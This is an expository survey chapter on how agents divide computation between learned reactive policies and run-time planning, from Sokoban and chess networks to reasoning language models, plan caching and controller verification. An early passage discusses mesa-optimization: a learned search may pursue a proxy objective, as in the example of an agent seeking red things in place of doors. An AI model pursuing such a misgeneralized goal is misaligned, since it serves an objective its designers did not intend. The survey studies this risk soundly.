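Sokoban fits the first half of this argument well. The levels vary too much to memorize, and DRC has only 1.29 million weights and uses the same few path-extending rules on every square. The chess results fit the second half. Leela's network has a fixed number of layers for each move and many more weights for storing patterns. Its look-ahead is partial and mixed with rules of thumb, which sometimes override it.

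The fit is loose, however. DRC applies the same weights to every square by design, which makes a rule like "extend the path by one square" unusually easy to learn. Extra time isn't essential, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence. And when Taufeeque and colleagues retrained DRC with a "wait" action that carried as little as half the penalty of a move, the agent replaced many of its circles with waiting but didn't stall for longer overall. A more direct test would vary the pressure toward simplicity while keeping the task and architecture the same, which none of these studies did.

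The safety concern is that a learned search may pursue a different objective from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek red things, and would then competently go to the wrong objects in mazes where the doors are blue.

The 2025 Sokoban study concludes that DRC is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. DRC does create, prune and choose between partial plans, but it is more debatable whether it has an explicit objective. Targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it, which can be interpreted as either a score or rules for drawing routes. In 2024, the researchers looked for a value attached to each plan and found none, though they had little confidence in that result.

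If path strength does serve as the objective, it differs from the reward. Training penalized every step, but path strength doesn't reflect length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because shorter paths connect a box to its target sooner. The difference is therefore harmless in ordinary levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues used the agent's reliance on which path connects first to make it take the longer of two routes.

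## Are language-model agents reactive policies or planners?

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a text describing the situation, carries out the action in the model's reply, adds the result to the text and repeats. The action could be a line of code, a click on a web page or a move in a puzzle. A model that replies with an action immediately chooses it in about one forward pass, like the chess networks that play without search. Many models now write reasoning tokens first, and a model that writes 20,000 of them runs 20,000 more passes before it acts.

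### How much fits into one forward pass

In a single pass through a transformer, each layer computes a token's activations from those the layer below produced for that token and the earlier ones. Information never moves back down the layers, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of calculations can be when each needs the result of the one before. A longer text or a wider layer lets more calculations run in parallel but doesn't raise this limit.

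Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate an upper limit on the length of this chain. They split a network's arithmetic into steps with at most two inputs, so adding four numbers takes two steps (two pairs at once, then the two sums). Then they count the steps on the longest path through the network for one token. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion weights, the path has at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps for a text of T tokens. The limit is 11,662 steps at the maximum text length, and doubling that length would add only 20. Working out the result of a single move could take many of these arithmetic steps. Both this paper and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) contrast this with recurrent networks, where the path grows in proportion to the length of the text.

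Theorists describe the limit on a transformer's forward pass with *threshold gates*, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that such circuits can simulate a transformer's forward pass if the number of bits in each activation grows only logarithmically with the text's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than is practical.

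TC⁰ is enough for counting, adding and multiplying. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, point out that it is probably not enough for *graph connectivity*, the problem of deciding whether a list of one-way streets contains a route from A to B. This limit depends on an unproved conjecture about complexity classes, as do the theorems on policy size. Connectivity is the easiest form of planning, because the input lists every state and every move between states. An ordinary planning task lists only the actions, and the graph they imply can be exponentially larger.

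Like the theorems on policy size, these results do not rule out success on any particular small task. A large transformer might still find every route on a map with 50 junctions in one pass.

### What reasoning tokens add

A language model's last layer produces each reasoning token, and its first layer takes that token as input on the next pass. Each token therefore lengthens the chain of dependent calculations.

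To find out how much this helps, Merrill and Sabharwal had a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer whose head moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token per machine step, recording what the head wrote and which way it moved. To get the symbol now under the head, which it needs for the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and copies what the head wrote then. With *t* tokens it can therefore carry out *t* steps of any such machine. The tokens can't add much more than that, because an ordinary program can reproduce whatever a transformer does with *t* tokens on an input of length *n* in roughly t² + n² steps.

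| Reasoning tokens for an input of length *n* | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most what a program can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory, so probably not connectivity |
| About *n* | Any task of tracking a fixed number of conditions through a sequence of events |
| About *n*² | Connectivity, among others |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

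*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for circuits. A transformer with T reasoning tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, for instance by writing down each gate's output in turn. In one experiment, small transformers had to combine a long series of rearrangements of five items. When they didn't write down intermediate results, their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing would give.

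The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also relies on a simplified form of attention and a slightly modified normalization step.

Whether a language-model agent is reactive depends on what counts as an action. The model computes each token with the same fixed function of the text so far, so it is a reactive policy for writing text. But if that text works out the consequences of several options before the agent chooses one, the agent as a whole is planning at run time. AlphaZero's network guides a search program that people wrote, whereas in a reasoning language model the learned policy chooses every step of the reasoning, including which option to examine next, what result to predict for it, and when to stop.

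### Why hard tasks stay hard

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a task with on/off features has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Transformers with polynomially many reasoning tokens can solve only the problems in P, so unless P = PSPACE, some planning tasks need more than any polynomial number of tokens. Choosing new weights for each task size probably wouldn't help, because the weights would then act as advice, and the theorems about small, fast policies would apply to the model and its reasoning together.

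Reasoning tokens thus give the agent a planner's strengths and its main weakness, which is that planning takes time. A model that wrote one token about each state of a task with 60 binary features, at 1,000 tokens a second, would need about 37 million years. Like any other planner, the model depends on the task having structure that lets it skip nearly all the states.

### The same tasks with and without reasoning

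In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to find one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then a list of words whose numbers it had to add up. The plan is obvious, and each step is to look up a number and add it to the total. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning tokens, failed at even four steps in a single reply. Its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, could carry out more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

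The theorems can't explain V3's failure, because adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so a single forward pass could in principle do it. Trained models can evidently fall far short of what their architecture allows. Reasoning tokens help by splitting one difficult calculation into many easy ones.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how early mistakes affect a model's later work in a long task. They planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and found that models without reasoning, even large ones, then made more mistakes. The planted answers did not have this effect on reasoning models. An agent works from a growing record of its own actions, so this difference matters more for agents than for models that answer single questions.

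Models are also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, made models answer math problems immediately and estimated how long the problems take people. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that take people about 3.5 minutes, and the problem length at which models succeed half the time had been doubling every nine months. An earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reported that adding text such as "1 2 3" before the answer raised the same model's score on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Filler adds no serial steps, because it carries no results from the top layer back to the bottom. It gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, so some of these problems must have been limited by the amount of parallel computation rather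 than the number of serial steps.

On tasks that need few serial steps, reasoning can be useless or harmful. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations with single characters. Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning switched off when the prompt contained one worked example, and Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same either way on four tasks that it had nearly mastered. The paper attributes this to long reasoning introducing variations in format, which lower scores on such easy tasks more than the reasoning raises them.

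### From PlanBench to the Tower of Hanoi dispute

Language models did poorly on early planning tests. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests based on classical planning problems, included blocks-world tasks with at most five blocks. Even with so few blocks, GPT-4 failed most of these tasks, and several researchers concluded that language models can't plan.

Reasoning models reopened the question. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper from Apple, tested them on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones all the models failed completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began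 to collapse at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote fewer reasoning tokens as they approached the point of collapse, although they were mostly well below their token limits. Including a solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the design of the tests caused much of this. Each move takes about 10 tokens to list, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks, and some models stopped early and wrote that the list was getting too long. In River Crossing, where pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking certain rules, the versions with six or more pairs had no solution, but the scoring still marked models as failing them. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000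 tokens, though there were only a few trials.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles and the unsolvable river crossings. They also pointed out that output limits can't explain most of the failures, because the first wrong move came early. With eight disks, it came at around move 40 of 255.

Small, steady error rates explain the Tower of Hanoi results better than either side's original account. If half of all attempts contain an error by move 40 and the error rate stays constant, only about 1% will complete 255 moves without one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by giving models an explicit method for ten disks with shuffled labels and asking for the first *c* moves. As *c* grew, accuracy fell in a way that fitted a formula for accumulating small random errors. This would also explain why Shojaee and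 colleagues saw no benefit from supplying the method. A few lines of code can compute the best next move, so the puzzle mostly tests whether a model can apply a simple rule many times without error.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) avoided such slips by making the agent more reactive. It used a separate language-model call for each move of a 20-disk puzzle, discarded replies that looked unreliable, and repeated the call until one answer led by a set number of votes. The system made all of its more than one million moves correctly.

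Neither a shortage of tokens nor a slow build-up of errors plausibly explains the failures on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. River Crossing offers more choices at each step, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of it.

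### Frontier models against classical planners

Models have since caught up with specialized planning programs. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated with 2026 models), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The blocks-world tasks had up to 477 blocks. Each model received a task's formal description and had to write a complete plan without tools. A separate program checked every action in the plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes per task. Scorpion Maidu, the planner in the table, won one of the competition's main tracks. The last column shows results for tasks in which random strings replace all the names, so that words such as "truck" or "stack" provide no clues.

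| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 29 | 3 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 6 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running elevators) | 45 | 6 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
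| Spanner | 30 | 3 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 2 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All (360) | 234 | 20 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 had solved none of these tasks. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably accounts for its lead over GPT-4.1, though the two models differ in other ways. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

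The results with random names make it unlikely that Gemini was just recalling familiar tasks. In its reasoning text, it often identified four of the eight disguised domains (blocks world, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never identified the other four. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group when the names were random. If recall explained its success, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognize.

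The totals don't show the large differences between domains. Gemini was far ahead of the planner in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times, but the planner was far ahead in Rovers and well ahead in Sokoban. The graph networks that learn general policies had similar strengths and weaknesses.

The models also need far more computing power than the planners, which typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

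### Following a known method or searching

A model can write thousands of reasoning tokens without searching. In the blocks world, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then stacked them into the goal arrangement. This simple general policy needs reasoning tokens mainly to keep track of where the blocks are.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro blocks-world tasks in which it had to dig certain blocks out of their towers and stack them in a given order. When it succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, however large the task. Search effort usually grows much faster than plan length, so a constant rate looks more like a model applying a known method and working out the result of each step. Bohnet and colleagues reach a similar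 conclusion, although they could read only summaries of the reasoning. Failed attempts tended to use the most tokens. At 47 tokens per step, the limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens in Corrêa and colleagues' tests would be enough for about 1,400 steps.

Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit. But in these tasks every goal block sat in a separate tower, and the bottom one was already on the table. Uncovering each block and stacking them in order therefore always gives a shortest plan, so these tasks don't involve the choices that make shortest plans NP-hard to find. With two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from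 21% to 10%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test search more directly in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave open-weight models 1,040 questions about planning tasks, and each model answered directly, with written reasoning, or as an agent with a scratchpad. The questions fell into two statistical groups. Some concern single steps, such as what the state will be after a certain action. Others require surveying many possible futures, such as whether some fact can ever become true. Larger models and written reasoning improved answers about single steps but hardly affected the ability to survey possible futures.

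With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B correctly predicted the next state in 76.2% of cases. It correctly answered 56.9% of the questions about which facts are reachable, but only 6.9% of those about which actions can ever become possible. The scratchpad, which should have helped with such questions, did not improve overall accuracy over ordinary reasoning in seven of the eight models tested with it. It consisted of four files in which the agent had to list the states left to explore, the states visited, dead ends and possible answers, as a search program would.

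Huang and colleagues then gave the model a complete list of reachable states in the prompt. Qwen's accuracy on reachable facts rose to 70.0%, but with an incomplete list it was lower than with no list. The models tested have at most 27 billion weights, and larger ones may search better. The evidence suggests that, in models of this size, written reasoning produces careful step-by-step simulation much more reliably than systematic search.

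### Handing the search to another program

An agent can also leave the search to a dedicated planning program. In LLM+P (2023), a language model translates a task from ordinary language into PDDL, the formal language that classical planners take as input. A planner then finds a plan, and the language model translates it back into ordinary language. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models on this kind of translation and found that some could write usable descriptions of actions and help turn ordinary language into formal tasks.

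This is close to Nilsson's idea of a universal plan that can call a planner, with the language model as the stored policy. The model still has to recognize when a situation calls for search, describe the problem, and use the answer, but it no longer has to keep track of thousands of states in text.

The translation then becomes the weak point. Huang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B write a Python program for each question that listed the reachable states. On the questions about reachable facts, accuracy fell to 35.4%, compared with 56.9% for reasoning in text. In 68 of 130 cases, the program contained a translation or listing error, usually because it described the task incorrectly and so explored the wrong states. Across all question types, the program listed the states correctly for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the agent answered all 325 correctly.

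In Lawsen's test, by contrast, models wrote correct programs for the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution appears in many textbooks. Programs that language models write for whole planning domains also do well, but the model can first correct its errors on training tasks. Huang and colleagues' agent had to get each new task right without such help.

A planner can prove that its plan reaches the goal or that no plan exists, while text written by a language model can't guarantee either. But the proof covers only the task as the language model described it. A plan checker has the same limitation, since it tests each action against the formal description and can't detect that the description left out a locked door.

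## How should computation be divided between training, storage and run time?

A planner, a reasoning language model and a trained network can often handle the same task. Which one needs the fewest computing resources depends on how many decisions the agent will make, how long its task stays the same and how quickly it has to respond.

### The break-even point

Suppose that training a network costs T, each decision by the network costs c, and each decision by a planner costs p. Over N decisions, training the network is cheaper if

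T + N·c < N·p, which means N > T / (p − c).

The chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate Stockfish give a rough estimate of N. Computing the training labels took about 8,864 days on one processor, or 766 million seconds. At 1.5 seconds per move, Stockfish could have chosen about 510 million moves in that time. The largest network needs 57 milliseconds per move, which raises the break-even point to about 530 million moves, if a second of computation counts equally on both machines. At 40 moves per game, that is about 13 million games.

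The dataset contains about 530 million positions, and labeling a position takes about as long as choosing a move in it. A network trained on a planner's answers therefore can't save as much computation as its training used until it has made at least as many decisions as it had training positions, unless labeling takes less computation per position than planning at run time.

The true break-even point is higher, because this estimate leaves out the training itself. The network processed about 41 billion training examples, which takes as many forward passes as choosing 1.4 billion moves, and adjusting the weights took further computation. The estimate also treats the network as equal to Stockfish, though the network plays much worse. A fairer comparison would use a version of Stockfish that searches just long enough to match the network. If that version took 0.15 seconds per move, the break-even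 point would be about 8 billion moves, even without counting the training.

On the other hand, run-time computation often deserves more weight, because someone is waiting for the result. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives a token generated while a user waits ten times the weight of one generated beforehand. With that weighting, the first chess estimate falls from 530 million moves to 53 million. A robot that has a tenth of a second to brake can't use a planner that needs a full second, whatever the weighting.

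If the world or goal changes, a trained network has less time to save as much computation as its training used. A chess service that makes a million moves a day would need about a year and a half to reach that point, at 530 million moves. If the rules changed every year and each change required new labels, the network would never reach it. A planner would only need the new rules in its world model. The rules of chess rarely change, but the layout of a warehouse might change every month.

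### Turning plans into rules

An agent can wait to plan until a new situation comes up and then store the result, so that it computes reactions only for situations that occur. *Becoming Increasingly Reactive* (Mitchell, 1990) describes Theo-Agent, a control program of this kind for a robot that searched a laboratory for garbage cans. In each cycle, the robot read its sensors and checked its stimulus-response rules, which assign actions to sensor readings. If no rule applied, it made a plan, carried out the first step and stored a new rule recommending that step.

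Each new rule covers more than the situation that led to it, because Theo-Agent works out why the step was justified and includes only the conditions that the justification depends on. In one run, the robot detected an object 41.5 inches away. It had the goal of approaching objects between 25 and 100 inches away, so it planned to move forward 10 inches twice. After the first move, the new rule applied, so the robot made the second without planning.

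The robot's first plan took 34.3 seconds. A similar plan in the next cycle took 5.5 seconds because the program reused intermediate results. Once the robot had rules for the situation, it needed only 0.2 seconds to decide. A rule therefore saves more time than it took to make almost as soon as the situation comes up again. But the rules are only as good as the planner and its world model, so they make the robot faster but not more accurate. The rules also depend on sensor readings and not on goals, so they can become wrong if the designers change the goals.

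Storing more rules also slows the robot down. Mitchell found that testing *r* rules took 80 + 14*r* milliseconds. Testing ten rules takes about a fifth of a second, but testing 2,400 would take as long as the 34-second plan. He suggested organizing the rules better or replacing them with a neural network of fixed size, whose response time would stay constant.

### When stored knowledge slows an agent down

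Steven Minton had already met this difficulty in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planner that learned rules for guiding its own search. A rule might make it reject an option that leads to a dead end. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) explains that such rules help only if applying them saves more time in total than testing them takes. When learned knowledge makes a system slower, researchers call this the *utility problem*.

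*A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* (Francis and Ram, 1994) works out when learned control rules slow a planner down. Suppose that a search without rules examines 1,000 states, taking 1 millisecond for each, and that rules reduce this to 100 states. The rules save 900 milliseconds of search, but the planner has to test them in each of the 100 remaining states, so they help only if testing all of them takes less than 9 milliseconds per state. The search can't become shorter than the solution, which limits the possible savings, while the time spent testing grows with every new rule.

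Storing whole solutions is safer because an agent that looks up a similar past solution and adapts it does the lookup only once per problem. If an ordinary search would take 1 second, and adapting the solution requires examining 100 possibilities at 1 millisecond each, the lookup can take up to 900 milliseconds before the agent loses time. In their comparison, Francis and Ram assume that a step of adaptation takes about as long as a step of ordinary search, which may not be true of a particular system.

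Minton's remedy was to estimate how much time each rule saved and took during use, and to discard rules that took more time than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules and solved problems two to three times as fast in three test domains. However, the estimates could be badly wrong, because PRODIGY estimated the time a rule would save from a single example and treated rules as if they didn't affect each other. *COMPOSER* reports that the resulting planner could be up to ten times slower than the original.

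Stored knowledge can also make an agent's solutions worse. Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, point out that an agent with a stored solution may use it and miss a better one that its original planner would have found.

### Planning for the states an agent is likely to meet

Theo-Agent has to reach a new situation before it can store a rule for it. Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993), in *Planning With Deadlines in Stochastic Domains*, instead predict which states are likely and compute a policy for those. They call this set of states the *envelope*. The method works as follows:

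1. Find a likely chain of states from the start to the goal. This is the first envelope.
2. Compute the best policy for the envelope, with a fixed penalty for leaving it.
3. Simulate this policy, find the states outside the envelope that the agent is most likely to reach, and add them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the deadline, and use simple default reactions in all other states.

In one example, a simulated robot moves around a building with 166 locations and can face four directions, which makes 664 states. Moves succeed about 80% of the time, and otherwise the robot may overshoot or slip sideways. One location is a stairwell that the robot can't leave after falling in. When the envelope, the set of states the policy covers, was small and left out the stairwell, the robot took the shortest path, right past the stairwell. Once the envelope included the stairwell and its surroundings, the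 robot took a longer and safer path. A policy for part of the state space can therefore be wrong even inside that part, because it treats every way out as equally bad.

In 620 runs with random starts and goals, the method typically found a near-optimal policy before an algorithm that worked on all 664 states had finished. Its decisions about how to spend planning time were partly precomputed, because it chose how many states to add in each round using statistics from 1.6 million data points that Dean and colleagues had collected beforehand.

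### Pairing a slow planner with a fast policy

Another option is to store responses only for goals that are a few steps away. *From Hybrid Systems to Universal Plans via Domain Compilation* (Barrett, 2004) defines a *universal(n) plan* as a structure that yields the best plan of at most *n* steps from any state to any set of goals, if such a plan exists. (A step can include several actions that don't interfere with each other.) Finding a plan takes time proportional to the structure's size. Unlike an ordinary universal plan, a universal(*n*) plan isn't tied to one goal, so it can still be used when the goal changes.

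To build the structure, a program writes a logical formula that is true exactly for the valid plans of *n* steps. It then rearranges the formula so that the parts joined by each "and" share no variables. At run time, the agent assigns a small penalty to each action and an infinite penalty to anything that contradicts the current state or the goal. It adds the penalties at each "and" and takes the lowest at each "or". The actions that contribute to the final total form the best plan. The agent doesn't need to search, because parts that share no variables can't conflict.

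For a blocks world with three blocks, the structure had 478 nodes for one step and 3,976 for four, far fewer than the 104,976 possible sequences of four actions. But its size grew exponentially with the number of steps, *n*, in Barrett's examples, and also with the number of variables and actions, so *n* has to stay small.

Barrett therefore combines the structure with an ordinary planner. The planner works slowly and sets subgoals, while the universal(n) plan chooses actions quickly and can recover from any disturbance that leaves the current subgoal within *n* steps. The planner has to replan only if the subgoal is farther away. A larger *n* takes more storage but interrupts the planner less often.

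Some recent humanoid robots divide the work in a similar way. A large network that processes images and language runs about ten times a second, and a smaller one uses the large network's output to issue motor commands more than a hundred times a second. If the large network needs 100 milliseconds and the motors need a command every 5, the small network has to choose 20 commands before it gets new output from the large one. It has to respond on its own to anything that happens in between, such as an object slipping.

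### Training on the results of search

In these systems, the planner stays the same while the store of reactions grows. *Expert iteration*, the method used to train AlphaZero, improves both together. The program plays against itself, using search to improve on the network's moves, and the network learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. Theo-Agent's rules could never recommend a better action than its planner would, but in expert iteration the training targets improve as the network does, because each search starts from better suggestions. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) applied this method to Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, a network that started from random play came close to perfect play in about three hours on one graphics card.

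Jones also measured how well training can replace search. He saved networks at many stages of training and had each play with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. On a 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much at run time to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computation at run time than in training, since search only has to improve the move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

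This trade-off implies a best way to divide computation between training and search. If the search computation per move, *s*, is proportional to T^(−1.18), where T is the training computation, then ten times as much training reduces *s* by a factor of 15. Over N moves, the total computation, T + N·s, is lowest when T is 1.18 times N·s. Training should therefore take slightly more than half of the total, however many moves the program will make. If the number of moves grows a hundredfold, training should grow about eightfold and the search per move should shrink to about a twelfth.

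These figures apply only if the exchange rate holds, and Jones measured it in one small game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similarly steady gains from additional training in Connect Four and Pentago, but this doesn't show that the exchange rate is the same. The computation needed for perfect play in Hex also rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column.

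### Computing before the question arrives

A language model can also compute between training and the user's question. A coding assistant, for instance, has access to the code before the user asks for anything. Lin and colleagues call this period *sleep time* and had models use it to write down conclusions drawn from the available text. When the question arrives, the model receives these notes instead of the original text.

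They tested this by splitting math problems into a background and a question. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. Before seeing the question, a model can work out that the player to move loses whenever the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. If the question is how many stacks of up to 2,024 tokens the first player loses, the model then only has to count them.

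With the notes, most models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy on both grade-school and competition problems, but OpenAI's o1 gained little. When models could use many tokens at run time, the notes slightly reduced accuracy on the grade-school problems, perhaps because they included irrelevant, distracting conclusions.

Writing the notes also uses tokens, so the total savings depend on how often the model uses the notes. With ten questions about the same background, the average number of tokens per question fell by a factor of 2.5, counting each run-time token as ten tokens spent on notes. The notes were less worthwhile with only a few questions, and they helped more when the question was easy to predict from the background. In effect, the model stores answers for the situations it predicts, as Dean and colleagues' robot did, and gains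 little in other situations.

The savings were smaller in a more realistic test, in which an agent had to add features to existing software. Lin and colleagues checked whether the agent changed the right files, but not whether the new code worked. Exploring the code in advance saved up to about a third of the tokens when the run-time budget was small. With a large budget, the agent did better without the preparation, possibly because it tended to change too many files when it had explored the code in advance.

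### Reusing plans from earlier tasks

An agent that has completed a task can also keep the plan for similar tasks. The system in *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) removes names and numbers from successful plans and stores each plan under a keyword, such as "mean calculation". For a new task, a cheap model picks a keyword. If a plan is stored under that keyword, a small model adapts it to the new task. Otherwise, a large model makes a new plan.

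On average, this cut costs by 50% while keeping about 97% of the accuracy of a system that always used the large model. In a test with 100 questions about company finances, it also reduced the total time by 27%. On GAIA, a set of varied tasks for AI assistants, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27, while the success rate fell only from 37.6% to 37.0%. The small model alone cost $3.16 but succeeded in just 19.4% of the tasks. GAIA tasks rarely resemble each other, so stored plans seldom helped at the start of a task. They helped more when the agent had to revise its plan during the task.

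The store starts out empty, so savings take time to build up. In one run on the finance questions, the system found a stored plan for 14% of the first fifth of the questions and 48% of all the questions. Choosing keywords and storing plans made up only about 1.3% of the total cost, even if no stored plan was ever used.

The old utility problem is much less serious here. Looking up an exact keyword took under 60 microseconds even with a million stored plans, whereas Theo-Agent needed 14 milliseconds per rule. The greater danger is using the wrong plan. Zhang and colleagues tested this risk on the finance questions by accepting similar keywords as well as exact matches.

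| Keyword match required | Questions with a stored plan | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| More than 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| More than 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Even exact matching had a drawback. When the system could store only one plan, it almost always had to plan from scratch, which cost $3.97 but gave 92% accuracy. The loss on these questions was therefore larger than the 97% average suggests. Similarity searches were also slow in large stores, taking about 150 milliseconds for a million entries.

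### Learning when to plan

An agent with both a policy and a planner must decide when to use the planner. Many language-model agents reason before every action. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is worthwhile in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, and in a maze-like search task. The researchers prompted the 70-billion-weight model Llama 3.3 to write a new plan at every step, every few steps or never. In both tasks, it did best when it planned every few steps.

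Planning at every step uses more tokens, but that doesn't explain why the agent performed worse. In the search task, the agent that always planned retraced its steps most often. Its plans were imperfect, and a new plan could undo progress made under the previous one. The planner that endlessly flips an irrelevant feature back and forth fails for a similar reason, even though each of its plans is correct.

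Paglieri and colleagues consider a new plan worth making if its expected improvement over the old plan outweighs the tokens it uses, the delay and the instability that frequent changes cause. The old plan becomes less useful as the situation changes, so planning again helps more after a surprise. The agent can't calculate these quantities exactly, and when told to plan "only when necessary", it tended to plan either always or never.

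They therefore trained a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion weights, to make the decision. It first learned from 1,024 Crafter games in which the large model had planned at various intervals. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for progress in the game and penalized it for every token it used for planning. The trained model scored 0.387, slightly more than the large model's 0.379, and generated 85% fewer tokens. However, the large model had no training on Crafter, and the token count leaves out the computation used to train the small model. By the break-even rule, that training saves computation overall only if the agent plays enough Crafter.

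Without the first stage of training, reinforcement learning produced a worse agent when the model could write plans than when it couldn't. By another language model's assessment, the agent completed 20% of its plans after both stages, compared with 16% after the first stage alone, and replaced outdated plans more often.

With a higher penalty, the agent wrote fewer plans and did only slightly worse. Paglieri and colleagues think the weights had begun to do some of the planning, though many of the written plans may simply have been unnecessary. Written plans also let people guide the agent. When people wrote plans for the trained agent, it completed the game by collecting diamonds, which it never managed by itself. Paglieri and colleagues point out that this kind of guidance requires an agent that has learned to work from written plans.

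## Can a learned controller be verified before it is used?

The way an agent stores its behavior also affects how thoroughly its designers can check it. Suppose the delivery robot must never drive into a stairwell. With a table policy, a program can go through every state, look up the action, use a world model to predict the next state, and mark all states from which the robot would end up in the stairwell. This takes a fraction of a second with 20 features but more than 36 years with 60, as long as it took to fill in the table. A short hand-written rule may allow a proof that covers all states at once, like Gupta and Nau's proof for the blocks world, but someone has to find that proof.

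Designers can check a planner's search program and world model separately. If they prove that the program returns only plans that are safe according to the model, the proof covers every task. However, the model may be wrong, and the planner may not find a plan in time.

A trained network has no search procedure to prove correct, and its inputs are often continuous, so its designers can't check them one by one. To verify the network, they have to prove properties of the function its weights define. Testing a sample of inputs is much easier but can miss rare errors, as it can with chess networks in endgames.

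### A collision-avoidance table in 45 networks

Researchers have studied these problems most closely in ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with others. Once a second, it takes in seven numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the system's previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

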